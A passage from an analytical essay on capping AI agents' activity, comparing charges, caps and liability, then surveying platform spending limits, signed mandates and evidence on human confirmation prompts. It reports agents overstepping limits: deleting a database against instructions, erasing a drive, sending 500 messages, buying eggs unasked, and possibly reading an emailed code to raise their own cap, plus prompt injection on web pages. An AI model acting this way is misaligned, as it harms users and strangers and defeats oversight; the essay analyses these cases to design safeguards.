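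Caps are also often easier to enforce. In Weitzman's example of an open-pit mine, it is nearly impossible to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but simple to check that the mine has installed the right equipment. Likewise, a platform can check whether an agent has reached 70 tasks without knowing how much harm it has done to strangers. Choosing the right cap, though, takes as much information as choosing the right charge.

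In practice, charges for expected harm are rare. Shavell notes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability rather than taxation governs most accidents, from oil spills to car collisions. Nobody has published the data a government would need to calculate the $2 for real agents, and the amount would change with each new model.

### Limits or liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also gives four tests for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risky activity, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

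The first test has a mixed result. Users know what a task is worth to them, which favours liability because liability leaves the decision with them. But they know little about how often agents make mistakes, and a platform or regulator with data on many users could know much more. The second test favours limits for agents that can do more damage than their users or developers can pay for.

The third test gives limits their strongest support. A trader who loses $400 of orders may never discover whose agent was responsible, and a lawsuit could cost more than the loss. Suppose only one victim in ten recovers anything. A strictly liable user then expects to pay 80 cents in damages for an unchecked task, but $1.20 for a checked one ($1 for the look and 20 cents in damages). So the user stops looking and delegates 92 tasks, and society loses about $239 a month. Looking saves the user money only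 if more than one victim in six recovers. Shavell suggests raising damages when injurers often escape liability, which here would mean awarding $4,000 for a $400 loss. But courts would need to know how often injurers escape, and someone would still have to sue.

Liability generally costs less than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone. Software narrows this cost gap. A payment company already adds up its customers' payments, so comparing the total with a limit costs very little. Limits on messages or deleted files would cost more to run if no company already counted them.

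The tests therefore favour limits where losses are small and spread over many strangers, and liability where victims can easily trace the harm to a user or developer with enough money to pay. Most agents could cause both kinds of harm, which is a reason to use limits and liability together.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) works out how to combine the two. In the model, a regulator cannot tell high-risk people from low-risk ones, so it must set one standard of care for everyone. Liability would let each person respond to their own risk, but it deters too little because some victims do not sue and some injurers cannot pay. Using both is best unless liability is so weak that it adds nothing or so effective that regulation is unnecessary. The standard can usually be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of damages leads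 the riskiest people to do more than the minimum.

The model is about care, but the same reasoning suggests that a cap combined with liability can be looser than a cap alone and still leave less waste. In the kettle example, suppose two users take the quick look, and one user's errors cost strangers $400 while the other's cost $800. The best numbers of tasks to delegate are 70 and 50. If victims recover their losses in three cases out of four, strict liability alone leads the users to delegate 75 and 60 tasks and wastes $6.25. A regulator who relied only on a single cap for both users would set it at 60 and waste $10. With both methods, the best cap is 70 and the waste falls to $5.

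In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) propose safety standards that firms can meet in advance in return for lower penalties or, in some situations, complete protection from liability. Without that protection, firms may do too little of something useful because courts can make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable. This theory is a reason to avoid strict caps on agents whose work benefits outsiders. If each kettle task were worth $2 to other shoppers, the best number of tasks would be 90, and a cap of 70 would only do harm.

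### Limits that protect the person who sets them

The most serious objection to the middle position is that users choose limits to protect their own money. Let hᵤ be what an error costs the user and hₛ what it costs strangers. A user who is not liable to strangers as long as they are careful chooses a limit where

b′(z) = x + p(x)hᵤ,

while the best limit for society satisfies

b′(z) = x + p(x)(hᵤ + hₛ).

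Suppose the kettle agent's errors also cost its user an average of $1 a task, perhaps because it sometimes buys the wrong thing. The user would then choose a limit of 80 tasks, but the best limit for everyone would be 60. The gap is still 20 tasks, as it was when errors cost the user nothing, because losing money makes the user more cautious without making them take account of strangers.

This gap does not arise when the only person who could be harmed is a buyer who knows the risk, like the informed diners in Shavell's restaurant example. A well-informed user can therefore set a sensible limit to guard against mistaken purchases by the agent, but a trader whom the agent accuses of fraud has no say in that limit.

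Businesses set limits for similar reasons. The paper *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls spending ceilings for agents a commercial requirement and mentions an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a broader budget for agents that write software, under which a firm would choose the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting the cost of computing, the expected loss from failures and the human attention required. Each firm decides how heavily to weigh these deductions, and the method does not require it to give a stranger's loss the same weight as its own.

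A dollar limit also misses harm that does not involve spending. Even a spending limit of zero would not prevent the false accusation in the kettle example or the 500 messages that OpenClaw sent to Boyd and his wife. *Bounded Loops* describes an agent that deleted a company's working database in July 2025 after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it. Another agent was supposed to clear a project's temporary files but erased an entire drive.

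Limits can use other units, such as the number of strangers an agent may contact in a day. A limit of 20 messages would have ended Boyd's problem after the twentieth message. Such a limit would not help with a deleted database, because the first deletion does the damage. For actions that nobody can undo, the useful controls are confirmation thresholds and scope restrictions, which remove the ability altogether.

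The database case also shows that an instruction to an agent is different from a limit on it. The agent had been told what to leave alone, but nothing in the software enforced the instruction. *Bounded Loops* reports a related defect in its own system, where everything an operator could inspect looked correct. Someone could have found the defect by asking which test would fail if the code enforcing the limit were deleted. A user who sees a limit on a settings page usually cannot check this.

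### Who could set a limit for strangers

Users know best what their tasks are worth, but they have little reason to consider harm to strangers, and they see only their own agent's mistakes. The limits they set are useful as an extra restriction, below a maximum that someone else sets.

Platforms can observe many users at once, so a messaging service could notice that hundreds of agents were contacting the same restaurant, and a card network could notice repeated payments to one shop. Platforms can also enforce a limit by refusing the action. Shavell uses the term gatekeepers for parties that can prevent a risky activity by withholding something it needs, such as a lender's money or an architect's signature, and explains that liability gives them a reason to do so. Without liability for harm to strangers, a platform that earns a fee on each transaction has a reason to set its limits high.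 Each platform also sees only part of what an agent does. The card network in the kettle example would see the purchase but not the accusation.

Insurers have a reason to estimate risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests tying premiums to safety standards and requiring developers or the firms that deploy AI to carry insurance, as drivers must. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a user who accepted a cap, or charge more for agents that may post in public. But insurers learn from claims, so if nine in ten victims never recover anything, most of the harm will be missing from insurers' figures and the limits they set will be too loose.

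A regulator can take account of harm that nobody sues over, and it loses no fees by setting a low limit. But it lacks detailed knowledge. A law that allowed every agent 70 tasks a month, for example, would be absurd for a firm that processes thousands of invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change after it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classifies systems largely by their intended use and the computing power behind the model. *Regulating AI Agents* also expresses doubt that authorities have the capacity to monitor what agents do.

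A regulator might instead limit the kind of agent that developers can build. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes maximum levels of agency, similar to emission standards, and developers would have to stop developing or deploying any agent that exceeded them. This would require an agreed way to measure agency, and it is closer to the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose than to a spending limit. It would not cap the number of actions an agent takes, so an agent well below the maximum could still phone a restaurant 500 times.

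As Shavell notes, victims often know more than the state about who is hurting them and how badly. A restaurant knows how many automated calls it can handle and could set its own limit, if it can tell agents from people. But a trader can't take a similar precaution if it doesn't know that an agent is about to accuse it of fraud.

No single party has both the knowledge and the incentive to set the whole limit, so the work probably has to be divided. A regulator could decide which harms to strangers a limit must cover and require platforms to count the relevant actions, including messages and public posts. Platforms have the data, so they could set the numbers, and they would have a reason to set them sensibly if they paid for some of the harm. Users could then choose lower limits for themselves. The hardest part would be limiting the total across platforms, because a user who reaches the limit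 on one service can continue on another, and no single platform would know the total.

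## Limits that agent platforms set now

Companies that supply agents with wallets, payment services and computing already limit what those agents can spend. They use per-transaction caps, spending limits, confirmation thresholds and scope restrictions, often several at once. Some of these limits apply by default, while others have to be switched on.

### Approving every purchase

ChatGPT Wallet in effect has a confirmation threshold of zero, since a person must approve every purchase, however small. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, the card network issues a payment token after each approval. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the agent pays with it and never sees the real number. An agent that tried to pay before approval would have no card number to enter, so OpenAI doesn't have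 to rely on the agent to wait. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

Like other confirmation thresholds, the approval adds care to each purchase but does not limit how many a user makes. OpenAI plans spending limits for a later stage, when users hand purchases over to their agents entirely.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks people will inevitably come to approve an instruction instead of each payment. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Once people stop approving each payment, the limits in the instruction have to replace the current security check. Shoppers may not want this soon, since Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many are still wary of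 giving agents the final say.

OpenAI takes no share of wallet purchases for now, so it has one less reason to set generous limits later. But Wagman warns that a platform that earns money from shops will have a conflict of interest its users cannot see.

Some purchases will also fail because of limits that were not designed for agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, explains that shops have tuned their fraud systems to stop automated checkouts, so these systems may decline legitimate purchases. OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from software. If agents identify themselves this way, shops will also be able to count them more easily, which they must do before they can limit them.

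### Instructions and enforced limits

A company can tell an agent not to spend more than $100, or it can make a larger payment impossible. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, takes the second approach in AgentCore payments, a service that lets developers' agents pay for online data, tools and content. According to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a language model may mistake a web page's response for permission to pay, or pay twice after a connection fails. An attacker can also plant text on a page that the model reads as an instruction. AWS therefore checks the limit in separate software that the model cannot change.

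Fireblocks, which provides companies with digital-currency wallets, does the same. Its payment agent's own code doesn't cap single payments or the total over a period. At most, the agent declines to pay when the balance is too low. The agent doesn't hold the keys to the money, so it must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks checks the request against rules the customer has set. An intruder who took over the computer running the agent could rewrite the agent but not those rules.

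Fireblocks also offers settings inside the agent, such as a list of permitted shops and a requirement to confirm payments. It presents these as an extra layer of defence and tells customers to rely on the outside rules for spending limits. The outside rules would also restrain the code-writing agents that worry Mitchell and colleagues, but the inside settings might not.

One of Circle's rules is an example of the weaker approach. Circle issues USDC, a digital token designed to be worth one dollar, and provides wallets that agents can operate. Its guide for agents tells them always to confirm new limits with the user before changing anything. An agent might ignore this, as the agent in *Bounded Loops* ignored an instruction to leave a database alone. But Circle also emails the user a one-time code, and the new limit takes effect only when someone enters the code.

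### Balances and nested caps

The simplest spending limit is to keep little money in the agent's account. Fireblocks advises customers to give each agent its own vault (a separate account), put in only what the agent needs for its work, and refill it on a schedule. The agent can then lose no more than the balance before the next refill, even if the other rules contain a mistake. This limits losses per period rather than in total, so if a company refills the vault to $200 every Monday, the agent can lose $200 a week.

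On top of the balance, Fireblocks recommends four further controls:

- a per-transaction cap, for example one USDC or less for an agent that makes very small payments
- an hourly or daily spending limit
- a list of permitted assets and recipients
- a person who must approve payments above a threshold, using a phone app

Fireblocks rejects any payment above a per-transaction cap. Without such a rule, an agent with enough money in its vault pays whatever the seller asks, and Fireblocks warns that nobody can reverse these payments. Keeping agents' vaults separate also prevents an intruder who controls one agent from spending another's money.

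Circle says its users must set caps per transaction, per day, per week and per month if they want one limit for all supported Ethereum-type networks. Each cap must be at least as high as the one before it. One of Circle's examples uses caps of $1,000, $5,000, $20,000 and $50,000.

The daily and weekly caps give people time to notice a fault before the agent reaches the monthly cap, which sets the largest possible loss for the month. With only the per-transaction and monthly caps, a faulty agent that paid out as much as it could would make 50 payments of $1,000 and lose $50,000 within minutes. The daily cap would stop it at $5,000 on the first day. If nobody noticed, it would reach the weekly cap of $20,000 on the fourth day and the monthly cap on the sixteenth.

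How much an agent can spend in 24 hours also depends on when its limit resets. Circle uses rolling periods, so a payment counts against the daily cap for the next 24 hours. GopherHole, a small platform on which agents hire other agents, resets daily limits at midnight and weekly limits on Monday, according to its *Spending Limits*. An agent there could spend a full day's allowance just before midnight and another just after. To limit losses to $100 in any 24 hours, a user would need to set GopherHole's daily limit at $50.

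Another problem is money that an agent promises now and pays later. On a blockchain, a user can approve another program to withdraw up to a set amount in future. Circle counts the whole amount against the caps when the agent gives the approval, and advises users to approve only what each program needs. It also warns that the caps do not restrict which programs the agent may use, so a user who wants that limit has to add an allowlist, which is a scope restriction. Circle says users can also set allowlists and blocklists to control which people or firms the agent may pay.

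### One purchase, check by check

AWS's service shows how these controls work together. Suppose the user who needs a kettle has an agent built on AgentCore payments, and the agent tries to access a product test that costs $3. The agent's developer has allowed it to spend $5 in an hour.

1. The user puts $20 into a wallet on the website of a wallet provider, such as Coinbase. The agent has no access to this site, so it never sees the user's card or bank details.
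2. The user separately gives the agent permission to spend from the wallet. Until then, the money is there but the agent cannot use it.
3. The developer's software opens a payment session with a budget of $5 and a time limit of 60 minutes.
4. The agent requests the product test, and the publisher's site replies that it costs $3.
5. If the developer has followed AWS's advice and put paid tools behind a gateway, the gateway checks whether this agent may use this tool with these inputs.
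6. AgentCore adds the $3 to what the agent has already spent in the session. The total is under $5, so AgentCore deducts $3 from the budget.
7. AgentCore obtains a token that works for this payment only, and the wallet provider signs the payment. If the signing fails, AgentCore puts the $3 back into the budget.
8. The publisher sends the product test, and AgentCore logs the payment.

If the agent then requests another $3 test, AgentCore blocks the payment because it would bring the session's total to $6, even though the wallet still holds $17. After an hour, AgentCore blocks every payment in that session. With Fireblocks, a company could require a person to approve payments above, say, $2.

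The checks cover who pays, how much, when and for which tool, but not whether the test is worth $3 or what the agent does after reading it.

Some sellers charge by usage, so they cannot state a price in advance. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes a method, supported by AgentCore, in which the agent sets a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. A dishonest seller could presumably charge the maximum every time. Fireblocks advises customers to prefer fixed prices when they cannot trust the website or the material the agent has read.

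A session budget is also a weaker limit than it appears. AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* requires every session to expire after between 15 minutes and eight hours, but it lets the developer omit the spending limit. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives $100 as an example budget. If the developer's software opened one eight-hour session after another, each with that budget, the agent could spend $9,000 in a 30-day month. With 15-minute sessions, it could spend $288,000. The wallet would normally run out much sooner, so the amount the user puts in may matter more than the budget the developer sets.

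### Who can raise a limit

A cap offers little protection if the agent, or one careless employee, can raise it. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, so that nobody can widen an agent's authority unnoticed. AgentCore instead prevents the same credentials from both making payments and setting or raising the budget. AWS suggests starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

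Cobo, another wallet company, does not allow changes to its limits during a job. It includes the limits in a "pact" between user and agent, fixes them once the pact becomes active, and immediately denies any payment above the per-transaction cap. A fixed limit protects a user who might otherwise agree to one increase after another, but it also stops a legitimate job that turns out to cost more than expected.

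Circle's emailed code lets one person change a limit in a minute or two. This is convenient for people who run their own agents, but many of them also want their agents to read email, and an agent with access to the inbox might be able to find the code and raise its own limit. A user could avoid this by having the codes sent to an account the agent cannot open.

These safeguards make it harder to raise a limit by mistake or fraud. They do not prevent the gradual loosening that supporters of a ban fear, since two managers can approve an increase every month if the business wants one.

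### Signed mandates

Each of these limits belongs to a single company's system. When an agent buys something, the shop, the payment company and the agent's developer each see only part of what happens. Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop accepts the order because the agent has a valid access token, a piece of data that proves permission to use an account. The user may have granted that permission weeks earlier for a different task. Only the agent's developer knows that this task did not include buying.

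A mandate, meaning a signed record of what a user authorised an agent to do, could carry the restriction to the shop. Luitel sets out how this would work:

1. The developer turns the user's request into limits that other companies' software can check. For the shirt, they might be a 15-minute search, no purchase, and no passing of spending power to another agent.
2. The user reads and approves these limits before the agent starts.
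3. The developer signs a record that ties the limits to the user's account, the agent and the task.
4. At the checkout, the shop verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the limits. In this case, it refuses the sale.
5. The shop, the payment company and the developer each keep a record with the same reference number for the task.

The signature is a code that the developer calculates from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. If an agent changed "no purchase" to "purchase up to $30", the signature would become invalid.

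According to Luitel, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each company received. It does not specify how long companies must keep these records or who pays when something goes wrong.

A mandate works as a limit only if someone checks it before the agent acts. If the shop ignores it, the mandate is only evidence for a later dispute. A shop has less reason than the user to look for grounds to refuse a sale.

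A mandate can limit only what people write in it. Wagman finds that agents' permissions mostly concern price, timing and the product, and would add the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask, such as before buying anything non-refundable. A mandate could also forbid public messages or allow no more than 20 telephone calls. But a shop could not enforce those terms, because it sees only the purchase. The website where the agent posted its accusation would have to check the mandate too.

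Agreed limits will matter more as people approve fewer payments themselves. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). By October it was promoting Agent Pay for Machines in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). A person cannot sensibly approve each of hundreds of small payments between two programs, so any control has to come from limits the user set beforehand.

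US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill covers agents that act for users with documented, limited and revocable authority, and would generally require them to keep records as they act. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that authority. But it does not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction with the shop's and the payment company's data. NIST's own proposed project would begin with agents inside organisations, where one body can see and control more of the system.

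### Limits on computing

Some limits apply even when an agent buys nothing. Companies and universities that use ChatGPT can set a monthly limit on each person's use, in dollars or credits, according to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. An administrator can set one limit for everybody, different limits for particular groups, and exceptions for individuals. A separate cap can cover the whole organisation's spending.

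Users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can ask for more if they need it. The administrator sees how much the person has used, reads their reason and then approves or denies the request.

This process helps with the main weakness of a uniform cap, which is that it ignores differences in users' needs. An administrator who reads requests and knows the staff is more likely than a regulator to tell heavy users from light ones, although employees may exaggerate how much they need.

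Limits on computing restrict activity more directly than most payment limits do, because an agent that sends 500 messages uses computing for each one, even if the messages cost nothing to send. Computing is still a rough measure, since writing a long report may use far more of it than publishing a short accusation that hurts a stranger.

Such limits may also take effect late. Developers who pay OpenAI in advance for direct access to its models can run up a negative balance, because access may continue after their credits run out. OpenAI deducts the overrun from their next payment and warns them: "Do not rely on the prepaid balance as an instantaneous spending cutoff." A delay like this does little harm if it only makes a bill slightly larger. It would be more serious for a limit on messages, since the agent would already have sent the extra ones.

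### What applies if nobody chooses a limit

Many users never change a setting, so the starting values matter. They differ widely.

| System | Who sets the limits | What applies if nobody sets one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | OpenAI | A person approves every purchase |
| Circle's agent wallets | The user | 100 USDC a month |
| AgentCore payments | The developer | The session expires within eight hours, with no spending cap |
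| Fireblocks | The company that runs the agent | The vault's balance |
| GopherHole | The agent's owner | No limit |

The example command in AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* sets a default budget of $5 a session. A developer who leaves that line out may have no cap.

Circle's default limit of $100 has little connection with the best number of tasks. At $40 per kettle, the kettle user could buy only two, which would leave society $13.80 better off, compared with $245 for 70 tasks. If each purchase cost 50 cents, the limit would allow 200 tasks, and the user would stop well before reaching it. The default would match the best number only if purchases cost about $1.43 on average. Circle presumably chose a cautious limit to prevent a costly surprise, and it seems sensible for that purpose.

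It is harder to establish how many people choose their own limits. AWS's launch announcement and Fireblocks's guide include no figures on how many customers set a cap or how high they set it. The companies could easily find out. Circle already labels each wallet's limit as custom or default, so it could publish the share of each without revealing anything about individual users. Such figures would help a regulator decide whether to require limits or only better defaults, because if nearly everyone keeps the default, changing it would have most of the effect of a law.

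### Harm that the limits do not count

As the theory predicts, most of these controls protect the user, or the company that runs the agent, from losing money.

Even for the user's own money, the controls apply only to payments, so they don't stop an agent from agreeing to pay. Heyneman's agent had only agreed to pay for the Davos sponsorship. Unlike a cap on commitments, a wallet's cap or ChatGPT Wallet's approval step would not have applied until someone tried to send the money. To prevent such a commitment, the limit would have to cover the agent's email or its power to accept contracts.

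AgentCore's gateway could help with harm that involves no payment, such as Boyd's 500 messages, because it can block an agent from using a messaging tool or check the agent's requests to that tool. However, the developer has to write that rule, and the people who would receive the messages have no say in it.

Website owners are starting to gain some control over how much agents do by charging them. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has a service called Monetization Gateway that lets owners set a price for each request an agent makes, according to a statement from Cloudflare's chief strategy officer quoted by AWS. A user's spending limit then also limits the agent's actions, and the owner's price determines how many it can take. An agent with $20 to spend in a day could make at most 2,000 requests at one cent each, or 200 at ten cents.

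This is close to the charge per task in Weitzman's comparison. If a restaurant could charge 50 cents for each automated enquiry through its website, agents would make fewer pointless ones, while users who really wanted a table could still enquire. The restaurant might set the price to earn money rather than to cover its costs. Users would then make too few enquiries, but they could at least choose another restaurant.

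Charging agents for access works only where the person harmed also controls that access. A restaurant's telephone line has no payment system for this, and a trader cannot charge for an accusation that an agent posts on somebody else's site.

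## Whether human confirmation limits anything

A confirmation threshold limits an agent only if the person who has to approve its actions sometimes reads a request and refuses, whereas a spending limit works even when no one is paying attention. OpenAI makes users approve every purchase from ChatGPT Wallet. Anthropic has dropped most approval prompts by default in its programming agent, Claude Code, partly because it thinks people no longer read them.

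### When it is worth asking

Suppose that an action goes wrong with probability p and that an error then costs L dollars. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is pL. A check costs the user c in time and attention and catches a share q of errors, so the expected cost with a check is c + (1 − q)pL. Asking is worthwhile when this is less than pL, which means when

L > c/(qp).

This is a case of a more general rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), under which an agent should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the other decision-maker's expected loss plus the loss caused by asking.

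If a check costs 50 cents (one minute at $30 an hour), the agent makes an error in one of every 200 actions, and the user catches half of its errors, the agent should ask for confirmation when an error would cost more than $200. If users stop reading and catch only a tenth of errors, the threshold rises to $1,000. The $67 threshold for the kettle agent comes from the same formula, with a $1 check, a 2% error rate and a user who catches three-quarters of the errors.

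L is the loss from an error, not the price of the purchase, so L is small for a $300 coat that the user can return. L should also include losses to strangers.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading, but an approval rate cannot prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if the agent made one error in 200. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is more telling, though some may just prefer a different plan.

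According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This may be true of some, but 17% of interruptions happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible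 action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the file contains.

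### How many errors people catch

Measuring q requires planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

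The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts make people careless, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the replacement for these prompts resists attacks.

People did better in an experiment with an everyday assistant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They approved 94.1% of the actions that the tasks required and refused the other 5.9%. If a refused task would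 have been worth $5, these refusals add about 30 cents to the cost of asking and raise the $200 threshold to about $320.

Careful work can still miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, such as a billing program ignoring refunds. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

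The table applies the threshold formula to these results, keeping the cost of a check at 50 cents and the error rate at one in 200.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Ask when an error would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Yan: people approving every action | 59.6% | $168 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: people reviewing code | 39.4% | $254 |
| Anthropic: testers early in a session | 17% | $588 |
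| Anthropic: testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2,000 |

The first row is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unrequested, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The assumed cost of a check is also too low for the second row. Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. The five extra minutes cost $2.50 at $30 an hour.

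Engineers have known for decades that this kind of supervision is difficult. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the idea that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to intervene well. Their experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the real difference may be smaller.

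If reviewers tire, asking them to confirm every action may let more errors through than asking selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. This result depends on the fatigue curve Turan assumed.

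### The purchase that nobody approved

Confirmation also fails if the agent does not ask for it. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes one case. In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler told Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop could deliver. Fowler had logged Operator in to grocery services that held saved card details, and then walked away from the computer. Operator chose eggs for $13.19, added a tip and a priority fee, and placed an order totalling $31.43. Fowler learned of it from a credit card alert.

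Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase. But the rule was part of the model's written instructions, which Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, and the grocery site would accept an order whether or not the model had followed them. OpenAI knew that the model sometimes failed to ask. Its *Operator System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, reports that in a test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

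According to the same document, confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. That could be right only if users caught nearly every mistake they were shown. If they caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, confirmations would prevent only about an eighth of the model's mistakes.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model with one that asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that required it, including every financial transaction in the test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 91% for the agent released in July, and again 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI no longer relies on the model to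 ask for confirmation.

The $31.43 egg order would not have needed confirmation under a $200 threshold. But that threshold assumes a 0.5% chance of error, and an agent that buys something when the user asked only for prices is much more likely to be making a mistake. For an order of that size, a 50-cent check that catches half of errors is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about 3%. A sensible rule would therefore make an agent ask before going beyond its instructions, however small the amount.

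### Wagman's checkout button

Wagman expects approval of every purchase to disappear and thinks it should. An agent is supposed to make decisions for the user, whereas the faster checkout button in Wagman's comparison only fills in the order form. Futurism similarly complained that Operator's users could not walk away and let it work.

Wagman admits that approving only the instruction creates a new problem. An agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday might book non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accept an offer from the airline's own agent that leaves out checked bags. The user has then authorised every payment and every company has delivered what the agent ordered, but the holiday is still wrong.

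A user who had to approve the flights separately might have noticed the dates. If the flights cost $2,000, then by the formula, asking is worthwhile even when users catch only one error in ten. Wagman's exception for non-refundable purchases would cover such flights, so the disagreement with OpenAI's present rule is about small purchases. For a $40 kettle, a check that catches half of errors saves the user 10 cents on average but costs 50 cents.

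Harm to strangers changes this result. If an error could also cost a trader $400, the same check prevents another $1 of expected loss and is worth making. But the user gets only 10 cents of the benefit, so they have little reason to read the request properly. Some of Yan's results fit this pattern. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 11 agreed to an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass and seven to a public post about their trip. But 30 let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which cost them nothing and took up somebody else's time.

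### Friction as a limit

A defender of constant approval can reply that the interruptions are themselves useful because they lead people to delegate less. In the kettle example, a user with no liability delegates 100 tasks. A 50-cent prompt cuts this to 95, even if the user never reads it.

But the prompt costs the user 50 cents of attention on each of the 95 remaining tasks, and nobody receives that 50 cents as they would a fee. Strangers avoid $40 of expected harm, while the user wastes $47.50 of attention and gives up tasks worth $1.25, so society is $8.75 worse off. A prompt that nobody reads makes society better off only if it costs the user more than $4 a task. The user then delegates fewer than 60 tasks, so the prompt works as a partial ban.

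If confirming each task takes the same effort, it also discourages the tasks that users value least, which need not be the riskiest. In practice, simple tasks may even get more oversight. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones.

Confirmation prompts seem to hold back some work. Anthropic reports that, at companies that adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, users of that mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). If prompts explain the whole difference, they had been holding back a fifth of the work users would otherwise have completed. There is no sign that this work was especially dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested,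 compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them could explain both results.

Refusals are much more selective than friction. In Yan's experiment, participants blocked most of the unrequested actions and few of the useful ones. But they were judging actions that an agent had already proposed, so the experiment cannot show whether prompts change which tasks people delegate.

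### Asking less often

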